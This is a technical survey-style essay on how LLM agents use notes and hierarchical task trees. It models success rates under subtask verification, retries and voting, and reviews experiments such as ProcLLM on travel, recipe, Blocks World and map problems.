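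In one example, a cart collects a load at one end of a track and delivers it to the other. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, so in the middle of the track it cannot tell which way to go. One bit of memory is enough to solve this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point, then drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear.

The agent can change its memory in two ways. It can use a separate action to change a bit, which takes at least one step each time. Or every ordinary action can also set the memory, which takes no extra steps but multiplies the number of possible actions by 2ᴸ for L bits. ProcLLM uses both. Appending to the notes takes a step, while the observation and reasoning that the agent writes alongside every action take no extra steps but are replaced by its next response.

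An agent with enough memory may still not learn to use it. Peshkin and colleagues gave two learning algorithms the same single bit of memory. With one loading point, both usually found the best route, which took nine steps. The researchers then added a second loading point, where picking up the load led to a penalty. One algorithm consistently learned a nearly optimal policy and the other did not, although one bit was enough for both. Similarly, GPT-oss-120b used its notes file less well than other models that had the same file.

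*My Brain is Full* describes a policy with k memory states as equivalent to a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which each state combines a state of the world with a state of the memory. The complexity results for memoryless policies therefore also apply to policies with memory. There is no known quick way to calculate the best use of a notes file in general, so an agent has to rely on what its model has learned and on instructions from people.

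The size of the notes limits how many different pasts the agent can tell apart. A file of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible contents. If more than 2ᵇ histories lead to the same latest output, at least two of them must also leave the same notes. An agent that sees only the output and the notes then has to treat those two histories alike. To respond differently to N histories, it needs

b ≥ log₂ N.

This limit is rarely a problem for a language model. The flight number in the Detroit booking was an F followed by seven digits, which allows ten million possibilities and needs only 24 bits. A thousand words of notes take up about 48,000 bits as ordinary text. The agent still has to record the right facts.

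ProcLLM's list of recent commands has more than enough capacity for a flight number, but it records nothing of what was in the files. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* includes a fixed-length window of past observations among the kinds of internal state an agent may have, whereas ProcLLM's list is a window of past actions. The agent has 14 possible commands, counting each permitted pair of an action and a file, so a list of ten can distinguish up to 14¹⁰ histories, or about 38 bits.

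The task tree is also a kind of memory. Peshkin and colleagues mention an earlier system, by Marco Wiering and Jürgen Schmidhuber, that learned a finite sequence of memoryless policies. ProcLLM with a task tree works in much the same way, because the current task appears in the context and changes what the agent should do with the same output. When that output is the tools specification, for instance, the agent should copy the details of the flight search during the third task and those of the accommodation search during the sixth. Recording which of the travel tree's eight tasks is current takes three bits. The scaffold keeps this record, so the agent cannot forget to update it, but the record has no room for other facts, such as which flight the agent chose.

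### When to write a note

If the latest output contains a fact that the agent will still need after its next action, the agent has to write the fact down now, keep repeating it in its responses, or find it again later.

If the fact is in a document that stays in the folder, rereading the document takes one step, the same as writing a note. The two options are about equally good if the agent will need the fact only once later. If it will need the fact more than once, a note saves steps because it stays on screen.

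Rereading does not work when one decision depends on two documents, because opening one removes the other from the screen. The agent gets stuck in a loop of reopening them.

Rereading also doesn't help when the information is no longer available. ProcLLM's output file contains only what the solver last printed, so a search for the return flight replaces the result of the outbound search. An agent that has not written down the outbound flight has to run that search again. The checker's feedback is not saved to any file. If the feedback lists two faults and the agent corrects one, it can no longer see the description of the other. The agent must correct both in a single action, write down the second fault before correcting the first, or use another step to run the checker again.

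Before its next action, the agent should therefore write down any fact that a later decision depends on and that is not already in its notes. It can skip the note if it can easily look the fact up again and will need it only once, without combining it with anything from another document.

The agent does not see its later tasks, so it has to guess which facts they will require. The author of the tree knows those tasks and can name the necessary facts in an earlier task's effect. When the Detroit agent's notes left out how to load the flights tool, it could recover by rereading the specification. If the missing fact had come from the checker's feedback, the agent would have had no file to reread.

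### What the notes cost

Writing notes takes steps away from other work. If the Detroit booking continued as its tree requires, it would take about 26 steps, seven of them additions to the notes. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent can spare those seven, but with a limit of 30, they would use up much of the allowance. The agent could save a step by reading the request, repeating its details in the response that opens the specification, and then appending both documents to the notes at once. But if it left a detail out of that response, it would have to read the request again.

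The notes also grow, and the model has to read all of them at every step. An agent that adds 100 words at every second step has 5,000 words after 100 steps, and has read about 250,000 words of notes in total. An agent that copies every result in full rebuilds the transcript that the design was meant to avoid. An agent can shorten its notes by overwriting the file, but it then has to reproduce everything it still wants and loses anything it leaves out.

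Mistakes in the notes can last for the rest of the run. With a full transcript, the original result stays in view alongside the agent's later conclusions. A last-action agent that writes down $270 for a $720 flight may see only the wrong figure from then on, and every later calculation will use it.

Still, copying a figure into notes once can be safer than looking it up repeatedly. Suppose an agent misreads the original 2% of the time, needs the figure for five decisions, and always reads its own notes correctly. If it looks up the original each time and its errors are independent, it has about a 10% chance of getting at least one decision wrong. If it copies the figure once, it has a 2% chance of getting all five wrong. The note is the better choice for a job that fails after any single error.

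A mistake does less damage if the agent later returns to a reliable source. The cart in the load example resets its bit every time it reaches an end of the track, so a wrong bit might waste a journey but would not persist. ProcLLM's completion checks can similarly limit the damage when the checker receives both the notes and the original, as it does for the travel dates but not for the price of the flight.

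## Theory: when dividing a task raises the chance of success

An agent with good notes has the facts it needs for its next action but can still choose badly. ProcLLM's designers expect a task tree to make each choice easier. The probability of a successful run is the product of the chances that each action is correct, so if a context that covers only the current subtask raises those chances, it also makes success more likely.

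### What the argument assumes

Hsiao and colleagues write that dividing a job into n subtasks helps if

P(full task) < P(subtask 1) × P(subtask 2) × … × P(subtask n).

Dividing a task produces this inequality only if the agent chooses better within each subtask. An agent that takes 100 actions, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, has a 37% chance of getting them all right. Grouping the actions into ten subtasks of ten gives each subtask a 90% chance of success, but the chance of completing all ten is still 37%. If the agent had a 99.5% chance of getting each action right, the overall chance would be 61%. The argument therefore depends on Hsiao and colleagues' untested assumption that a narrower context improves the agent's choices.

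Division adds actions, since every task in ProcLLM needs at least one check and usually a note, but a small improvement in the share of actions the agent gets right can make up for them. If division added 20 actions to the 100, the agent would have the same chance of success by getting 99.17% of its actions right instead of 99%.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which analyses when several agents do better than one, describes the evidence that models do worse with more to read as broad but not uniform. Most models fail well below their advertised context length, and accuracy falls with length even when the model finds the relevant passage. Accuracy per step also falls over a long job, partly because mistakes already in the context make new ones more likely. These findings favour short contexts that include the necessary facts.

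The product also covers only one sequence of actions, though usually many would succeed. In the Detroit booking, the agent reread a search result unnecessarily, which did no harm. The formula fits best when any error makes every later step wrong. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested such a case by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous result. The model's error rate was 4.9% per step, so the formula predicts that it would finish 45% of the chains correctly. It finished 51 out of 100 correctly.

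In the AAMAS 2026 conference version of their paper, Hsiao and colleagues add a second assumption, that an agent's success at a subtask depends only on whether the subtask's preconditions hold, not on what happened earlier. They concede in a footnote that whether this holds depends on "the verifier chosen and the stringency of task preconditions". The methods in ProcLLM's published trees have no preconditions, so only the completion checks can make the assumption true.

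The travel problem shows how dividing a task can fail. After paying $720 for the outbound flight, the agent might choose a return flight for $2,200. That price is within the user's $3,000 budget, so the flight could pass its own check, but only $80 would remain for two nights' accommodation. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) similarly concludes that handing parts of a job to separate agents offers little advantage when the parts depend closely on one another.

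### What a completion check adds

Dividing a task could help even if a narrower context made no difference, because it lets the agent redo one part without repeating the rest. Suppose a task has ten subtasks and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it completes the whole task correctly about 35% of the time.

Now suppose that a checker examines each subtask and the agent tries again until the checker accepts its work. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that get through. If the checker never rejects good work, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

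| Outcome | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | p | The agent moves on |
| Wrong and accepted | (1 − p)f | The agent moves on with an error |
| Wrong and rejected | (1 − p)(1 − f) | The agent tries again |

If the agent can retry without limit and its attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted work is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For p = 0.9, this gives:

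| False-pass rate | One subtask correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the checker accepts everything) | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 97.8% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, even a poor checker helps a lot, and retries add little work. At a false-pass rate of 0.2, the agent makes about 11 attempts at subtasks to finish all ten. If it checked only after doing the whole job, with the same false-pass rate, it would do about 21 subtasks' worth of work and end with a correct result only 73% of the time.

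A task with more steps needs a checker that accepts fewer wrong results. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the share of accepted results that can be wrong. To guarantee a 90% chance of success over a chain of N steps, that share must be below 1 − 0.9^(1/N), which is about 1% for ten steps and 0.1% for 100. For an agent with p = 0.9, the checker's false-pass rate must therefore be below 9.5% for ten subtasks and below 0.95% for 100.

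More retries cannot make up for a checker that misses this target, because they make the agent less likely to run out of attempts but don't change the share of accepted work that is wrong. When the checker is good enough, a generous retry limit adds few attempts on average. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent has up to 12 attempts at each of 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted work is wrong. The agent then has at least a 95.6% chance of success and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limit allows 1,200.

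The formula also implies that retries cannot make a weak model's accepted work as reliable as a strong model's. With f = 0.2, a model that is right half the time ends up with 83% of its accepted work correct, however often it retries. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They took programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests and ran them through a much larger set. Weaker models' programs failed the larger set more often, so some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, because problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and false passes were more common on harder problems.

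### When the checker rejects good work

A checker can also reject work that is correct. If it does so with probability r, Zhao and colleagues' result for a single check gives a reliability of

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.9, f = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the agent needs 2.1 attempts per subtask instead of 1.1. The probability of getting all ten subtasks right also falls, from 80% to 65%. Stroebl and colleagues regard wrong rejections as the lesser problem because the model can try again, but each new attempt is another chance for a false pass.

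Few studies of agents report both error rates for their checkers. *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports both for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that checked mathematical formulations of a drone-delivery problem. The model accepted one of 34 wrong formulations (2.9%) and rejected four of 39 correct ones (10.3%). At those rates, the agent with p = 0.9 would get all ten subtasks right 96% of the time. But the 2.9% is based on a single wrong acceptance, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The checker rejected correct formulations mainly because it demanded details of notation or units that the step did not require. A model judging one of ProcLLM's written effects could make the same mistake.

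Retrying can do harm when an action has effects outside the agent's folder. If an agent has bought a ticket and the checker wrongly reports a failure, the agent may buy another. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an action succeeds but the agent receives an error message or no reply. The remedy is to check whether the action has already taken effect before retrying, for instance by looking for an existing booking. ProcLLM's agent only chooses flights and writes down their details, so it can repeat its work safely.

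Checks cost time too, so the smallest possible subtasks are not always best. Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval between checks for a chain in which a failed check sends the agent back to the last accepted step. If each step fails with probability ε and a perfect check costs c times as much as a step, the agent should check about every

½ (√(c² + 4c/β) − c) steps, where β = −ln(1 − ε).

For GPT-6 Astra's calculations, with ε = 0.049 and c = 0.874, this comes to 3.8. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps used the fewest resources of any policy that met the target of at most 10% failures, and it failed on only one chain. However, a program did the checking in this test and made no mistakes.

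### Mistakes that repeat

All these formulas treat attempts as independent, but a model that misunderstands an instruction will probably misunderstand it again. In an extreme case, an agent always succeeds at 90% of subtasks and always makes the same mistake on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is still 90%, but retries no longer help. On a subtask it cannot do, it keeps submitting the same wrong answer until the checker accepts it by chance or the steps run out. Its chance of completing ten subtasks correctly stays at 35%, whatever the false-pass rate.

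Real agents fall between these extremes. ProcLLM's checker returns an explanation when it rejects work, so a second attempt may be better. But the agent sees the full explanation only until its next action, and it may return to the failed approach unless it notes what went wrong.

Checkers repeat their mistakes as well. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses answers that must pass several checks when some errors are harder to spot than others. The first check removes the obvious errors, so most of those left for the second are the kind the checker tends to miss. In Han's example, half the answers are correct to begin with, a check misses 30% of errors on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, reliability is 95.3%, lower than the 99.8% calculated by assuming that the checks are independent.

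Extra checks can't catch errors that the checker always misses. If such errors made up the entire false-pass rate of 0.2 in the earlier table, checking each subtask ten times would leave the chance of completing the job at 80%. This is a particular risk when the same model does the work and checks it. Han cites a study of 14 open models by Tsui (2025), in which the models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Han advises using a different model or a different source of evidence instead of repeating the same check.

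### Checking against a symbolic state

One way to avoid false passes is to take the judgement away from the model. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) describes a classical HTN planner that does this. It calls ChatGPT for help when none of its own methods leads to a plan. ProcLLM instead uses a task network to direct a language model.

In one of its test problems, ChatHTN plans a package delivery, and its symbolic state records where each truck and package is. If it has no method for a task, it prompts ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks, giving it the task, the current facts and the available actions. It then simulates those steps with its action models.

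The planner inserts a verifier task after the steps for each compound task. The verifier task does not change the state, but its precondition is the effect that the compound task should have achieved. For a delivery, the package must be at its destination. If ChatGPT leaves out the step that unloads the truck, the package will still be in the truck in the planner's state, so the precondition will fail and the planner will reject the steps. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also add verifier tasks after their own hand-written methods, because steps from ChatGPT sometimes interacted with those methods in unexpected ways.

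They prove that ChatHTN is sound, meaning that every plan it returns achieves the effects of its tasks. Its false-pass rate in the earlier formula is therefore zero. The proof covers the plan, not its execution, and assumes that the initial facts and action descriptions are accurate. It does not establish that the written effects capture what the user wants. Their definition only requires each effect to hold when the steps for its task end, so a later task could undo it.

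The guarantee also does not ensure that ChatHTN finds a plan when one exists. The team tested it on one typical problem in each of three areas (package delivery, household chores, and search and rescue), removing some of its methods each time. Because ChatGPT's answers varied, they allowed five tries per problem. With no methods for moving a package by truck, for example, ChatHTN failed on its first try after five calls to ChatGPT and succeeded on its second after two. When they made the problems impossible, ChatGPT still suggested steps, but the verifier tasks rejected them all. A follow-up paper, *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025), had the planner turn ChatGPT's suggestions into reusable methods. The planner then made fewer calls and solved at least as many problems.

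A model's judgement is less dependable than a verifier task, but it applies to more kinds of work. Few people could write a symbolic condition for "a flight that fits the user's preferences", and ProcLLM's users do not have to write one. A designer could also combine the two by using a short program to confirm that flight F3528556 exists and costs $720, and the model to judge whether it suits the traveller.

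### A million steps without an error

In the most extreme test of division so far, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate set of model calls for every move of the Towers of Hanoi, with no checker (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

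Each call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passed both to the next call.

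To correct errors, the scaffold asked for at least three answers to every step and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), since these were often signs that the model had become confused. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the correct answer gets k votes ahead first is

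1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

About one in 1,000 answers of normal length had an error. At exactly that rate, a run with one attempt per move would have less than a one in 10⁴⁵⁰ chance of completing the puzzle. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate falls to about one in a billion per move. The chance of a perfect run is then 99.9%, and the actual run had no errors.

The formula assumes independent errors, and the errors in this run were nearly but not fully independent. Most steps needed only the first few votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues publish for this step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Two of these answers contain the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the scaffold counted their votes separately.

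The result shows that division and voting can keep a model accurate through a very long procedure, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt contained the correct procedure, so the model never had to work out how to divide the job. The position and previous move contained everything the next call needed, so the model did not have to decide what to write down. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the scaffold could count votes by matching identical replies. Counting would be harder for a task like booking a trip, where two agents might choose different but equally good flights. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a known procedure from finding one. In a smaller experiment on multiplying five- and six-digit numbers, they had the model propose the subtasks as well and vote on them, and accuracy improved as they required more votes.

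Even when the procedure is known, voting fails if some steps are too hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap sides, again with the full strategy in the prompt. With 11 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 143 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 14% of runs when each call made one move, and in 76% when the scaffold added voting. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and the success rates fell to 0% and 16%.

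The model got most moves right almost every time but failed more than half the time on a few, often by dropping a piece from a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position. Voting makes such errors more frequent. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%.

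Pushkin and Abbé did better by giving each call more to do. When the first answers to a step disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves at a time from both the current and the previous position, then combined the predictions for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces from 16% to 56% but used more than four times as many tokens. On longer versions of the puzzle, GPT-5.2 without voting also did better when it could make several moves per call instead of one. The hard steps differed considerably between models, so when an agent keeps failing at the same subtask, trying a different model or a larger subtask may help more than dividing the work further.

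## Controlled experiments: the same agent with and without a task tree

Hsiao and colleagues tested ProcLLM on four types of problem: booking a trip, finding a recipe, stacking blocks and moving units around a map. They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent followed a task tree written by people. In the second, it followed a tree written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they report this condition only for the blocks and the map. In the third, it had no tree, only a single task and the condition for completing the whole job. All the agents had a limit of 100 steps and the same standing prompt, which included the instruction to take notes after each read.

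The agents ran on three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b, and Nvidia's Nemotron-70b. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

### Travel planning

The travel test had 43 requests. An agent got credit for a stage only if it had also completed the earlier ones, so the last column counts complete bookings.

| Model | Tree | First flight | Both flights | Flights and hotel |
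|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | Hand-written | 81.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Nemotron-70b | None | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-70b | Hand-written | 53.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |

Converting these percentages back into numbers of requests gives the success rate at each stage for agents that had made no mistake so far:

| Stage, with a tree | GPT-oss-120b | Nemotron-70b |
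|---|---|---|
| First flight | 35 of 43 (81%) | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Return flight, if the first was right | 26 of 35 (74%) | 18 of 23 (78%) |
| Hotel, if both flights were right | 17 of 26 (65%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The agent already has a working search program when it reaches the return flight, but only Nemotron did better there than on the first flight. Both models did worst on the hotel, and Hsiao and colleagues do not explain why. If GPT-oss-120b had maintained its 81% success rate at every stage, it would have completed 54% of the bookings instead of 39.5%.

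With only 43 requests, that last figure is imprecise. For a success rate p over n problems, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Chance cannot plausibly explain GPT-oss-120b's improvement from 0 to 17 successes out of 43, because the intervals for the two success rates (0% to 8% and 26% to 54%) do not overlap. The evidence is weaker for Nemotron's complete bookings, which rose from none to five. If the tree made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 32 chance that all five requests favoured it. Nemotron's improvement on the first flight, from one request to 23, is much clearer.

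### Recipes, blocks and units

For the recipe problems, Hsiao and colleagues had GPT-4 generate a database of dishes, then built each problem by picking a dish and adding spare ingredients to its list. Over 20 problems, a hand-written tree raised GPT-oss-120b's success rate from 0% to 25% and Nemotron's from 50% to 80%. Nemotron's intervals overlap (30% to 70% without the tree, 58% to 92% with it), so its true gain could be small. Nemotron also did better without a tree than GPT-oss-120b did with one, so the model mattered more than the tree on these problems.

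The Blocks World problems come from PlanBench. In that benchmark, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of problems with three to five blocks after seeing a solved example. Hsiao and colleagues left out the solved example and used up to nine blocks. Success fell as they added blocks, but GPT-oss-120b still solved 70% of the problems with a hand-written tree, compared with less than 5% without one.

Much of the hand-written tree's value here may come from its strategy of unstacking everything first. In the published nine-block problem, seven blocks start in one tower and the goal is a stack of six. An agent following the tree moves six blocks to the table and then stacks five, which takes 22 actions because each move requires lifting a block and setting it down. No shorter plan exists. The agent doesn't have to search for this plan, because it can read the unstacking order off the starting tower from top to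 bottom and the stacking order off the goal from bottom to top.

GPT-oss-20b with a tree also did significantly better than GPT-oss-120b on Blocks World. The 2025 version of the paper leaves unclear whether the 120b agent had a tree, but Hsiao and colleagues specify in the 2026 version that it did not. They add that the smaller model often came close to the larger one when both had trees. This is better evidence that a tree can make up for a smaller model, because the 120b agent without a tree solved fewer than 5% of its problems.

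In the published map problem, the agent needs at least nine units on each of three locations next to the target. The units start in three groups, each one step from a different one of these locations, so sending each group to its own location solves the problem. The agent must move at least 27 of the 45 units but needs to choose only three destinations. Adding units makes the answer longer without making the strategy harder to find. This may be why Hsiao and colleagues found that difficulty did not rise in proportion to the number of units. They suggest studying whether the model exploits the structure of the problem. The hand-written tree includes instructions to do so by sorting the units into three groups.

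The tree improved success on the map problems for both GPT-oss models. With ten units per group and six required at each location, GPT-oss-20b with a tree beat GPT-oss-120b without one. A tree also slowed GPT-oss-120b's decline as the problems grew, on both the blocks and the map. The smaller model benefited less in this respect. Hsiao and colleagues suggest this may be because it was running into limits on how much text it could handle.

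### Steps and running time

Agents with a tree took fewer steps on three of the four problem types, but each step took longer on average. The tree did not significantly increase the total time per problem. On Blocks World, GPT-oss-20b with a tree could be both faster and more successful than GPT-oss-120b.

The reduction in steps is a poor measure of how efficiently the agents worked. Without a tree, most failed runs in travel, Blocks World and unit movement used all 100 steps, so any agent that finished would bring down the average. Comparing only successful runs would be fairer, but GPT-oss-120b had no successful runs on the travel problems without a tree.

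The recipe problems were the exception. GPT-oss-120b without a tree finished them quickly but was always wrong. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that it treated the request as a question to answer directly, without looking anything up in the database. Adding a tree was therefore an improvement, even though it made the agent slower.

### Planning or note-taking?

The agents with trees differed from the others in several ways at once. They had an order of work, advice on how to solve the problem, a narrower goal at each step, and a check with feedback after each part. Their trees also included separate tasks for taking notes. The table shows the number of these note-taking tasks in the hand-written trees, excluding entries the agent can never reach.

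| Problem | Tasks in the tree | Tasks that only record a document in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 8 | 4 |
| Recipes | 3 | 2 |
| Blocks World | 4 | 2 |
| Unit movement | 8 | 2 |

The only other task in the recipe tree is the job itself. The tree contains no plan for choosing a dish, so the improvement must have come from having the agent record the documents first, from the checks, or from both. Having to pass two tasks before the main one also makes it harder for the agent to answer without consulting the tools.

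In the other problems, GPT-oss-120b often failed without a tree because it kept rereading the same documents without taking notes. Its score of zero on travel is therefore a poor measure of how well it can plan a trip. Any change that got it to write things down, such as the longer goal that helped on Blocks World, would probably have produced some of the improvement. Hsiao and colleagues give no success rate for the longer goal.

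Nemotron's results are better evidence that a tree does more than this. Without a tree, it still took notes on the request and the problem specification, but it got the first flight right only once in 43 attempts, compared with 23 times with the tree. The difference still cannot be credited entirely to planning, because the tree also included an instruction to take notes on the flight search tool and a check that those notes were complete.

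Four more conditions would help separate these explanations:

- no tree, but a goal that includes taking notes
- the same tree without its checks
- the whole tree as text in the prompt, with the agent free to choose its next task
- no tree, but a full transcript of earlier actions and results

Without the last of these, the results show only that a tree helps an agent that has already lost its history.

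The trees also contain their authors' knowledge of each problem. Hsiao and colleagues designed two of the four problem types and wrote a separate tree for each type. They did not test a tree on a type of problem that was new to its author. Their simplified version of the travel benchmark was also much easier than the original.

### The same procedure, delivered in two ways

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested a condition similar to one of the missing ones. They gave two groups of agents the same written procedure. One group received all of it in the prompt, while the other received one step at a time and had to report a result before getting the next. The agents worked through business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods, in 15,475 trials with four open-weight models. Unlike ProcLLM's agents, they worked within a single conversation.

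Schabert and Peters counted an answer as grounded only if it was correct and the agent had called at least half the tools the procedure required. The table gives grounded success rates and the change in all correct answers, grounded or not.

| Model | Whole procedure, grounded | One step at a time, grounded | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
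| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Only the smallest model clearly improved in grounded success, and about two-thirds of that gain came from answers that had already been correct but were now backed by the required work. Its overall rise in correct answers could have been due to chance. The three larger models gave significantly fewer correct answers when given one step at a time.

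Delivering the steps separately made agents follow the procedure more closely. Ministral called at least half the required tools in 95% of trials, up from 76%, and Kimi in 99%, up from 95%. The share of trials in which agents answered correctly without doing the required work fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% to 0.3% or less. But when the threshold was all the required tools instead of half, GLM and Kimi did slightly worse with separate steps. Separate steps also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

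The effect varied with the type of procedure. Averaged over the models, separate steps raised grounded success by 39.8 points on traffic spoofing detection, where agents given the whole procedure often failed to follow it. Separate steps lowered grounded success by 21.6 points on video classification, where an agent has to look ahead through branching decisions. ProcLLM's agent cannot see its later tasks either, so a tree with similar branches might have the same problem.

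The procedure's content mattered more than how the agent received it. In a separate test on 12 of the business areas, DeepSeek gave correct answers in 60.8% of cases with the original procedures. Schabert and Peters then rewrote them to name the exact tool for each step, give decision thresholds and cover unusual cases. The success rate was 82.6% with the rewritten procedure in the prompt and 78.0% with it delivered in steps. Agents in ProcLLM's no-tree condition had no such procedure, and they might have closed much of the gap if their prompt had included the tree's contents.

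The comparison has some limitations. Only the agents with separate steps received certain instructions, such as to treat an empty reply from a tool as a success. Schabert and Peters also debugged the procedures using records from those agents, which may have given those agents an advantage. And the server moved on when the agent reported finishing a step, without an independent check like ProcLLM's.

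### Stronger models

The models in the ProcLLM experiments are far behind those of late 2026. On an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 51 and GPT-oss-120b scores 12, according to the firm's *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*. GPT-oss-120b scores 0% on two tests of agents, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Even the small GPT-5.6 Luna scores 12% on the first and 50% on the second, according to the firm's *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*.

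Blocks World is no longer difficult for the strongest models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro solve it, and that 3.0 Pro's plans are close to the shortest possible. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.0 Pro lists the blocks on top of each block it needs and deals with them in order. A tree that supplies this strategy adds little for such a model, although a model that sees the whole problem at once has an easier task than ProcLLM's agent.

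On the benchmark of full travel planning in *TREK* (2026), the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for only 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Its plans contained no invented facts in 94.9% of cases and were physically possible in 86.3%, but they met all the traveller's needs in only 50.7%. A tree like ProcLLM's, which makes the agent look up a flight before choosing it, deals mainly with errors that GPT-5.6 rarely makes. To help with its other errors, a tree would need tasks in which the agent compares the whole plan with the whole request.

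Written procedures can still help strong models when the work requires specialist knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when they seem relevant. Unlike a task tree, a skill does not control the agent's next step. On 87 tasks, skills prepared by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations of model and scaffold improved. GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points in one scaffold and 19.7 in another.

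Hsiao and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from procedural knowledge, and the smallest model in Schabert and Peters's experiment gained the most. But in *SkillsBench* the weakest combination, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, at 4.1 points. A model may gain little because it is too weak to follow a good procedure, or because it is strong enough not to need one. Skills also added more in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6) or mathematics and operations research (9.7), where models had probably learned more of the necessary procedures in training.

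### Trees written by people and by models

On Blocks World and the map problems, agents with trees written by Gemini did better than agents with no tree, but the comparison with hand-written trees was mixed. Hsiao and colleagues think model-written trees are generally less detailed than human-written ones. They published one Gemini tree per problem type, so their results do not show how much tree quality varies between attempts.

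These agents also did not write their own trees. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can solve Blocks World itself, wrote trees for GPT-oss, which mostly could not solve it without help. The improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge.

In *SkillsBench*, agents that wrote their own procedures, or skills, did worse than agents with none. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 lost 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5. Skills written by people added between 18.2 and 24.8 points for the same three agents. Li and colleagues found that some agents never opened the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some skills gave wrong instructions in confident terms. A scaffold like ProcLLM's would prevent agents from leaving skills unopened by putting each task in the prompt, but it could make wrong instructions more harmful, because the agent cannot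 skip a bad task.

In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) describe a bootstrapping problem in which a model that makes mistakes about the order of steps writes the structure meant to correct them. They recommend treating that structure as a hypothesis to verify. A program can test whether any task depends on itself and whether every branch ends in something the agent can do, while experts can review a sample or, where mistakes are costly, the whole structure. They also cite Minecraft experiments in which a model extracted a network of goals from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. Errors in the network reduced performance but did not necessarily make planning impossible.

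Formal task networks are even harder for models to write. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) reports that models struggle to follow the required structure and to divide tasks correctly. It also identifies the problem of automatically checking whether a well-formed network represents the job its author meant, which no syntax check can do.

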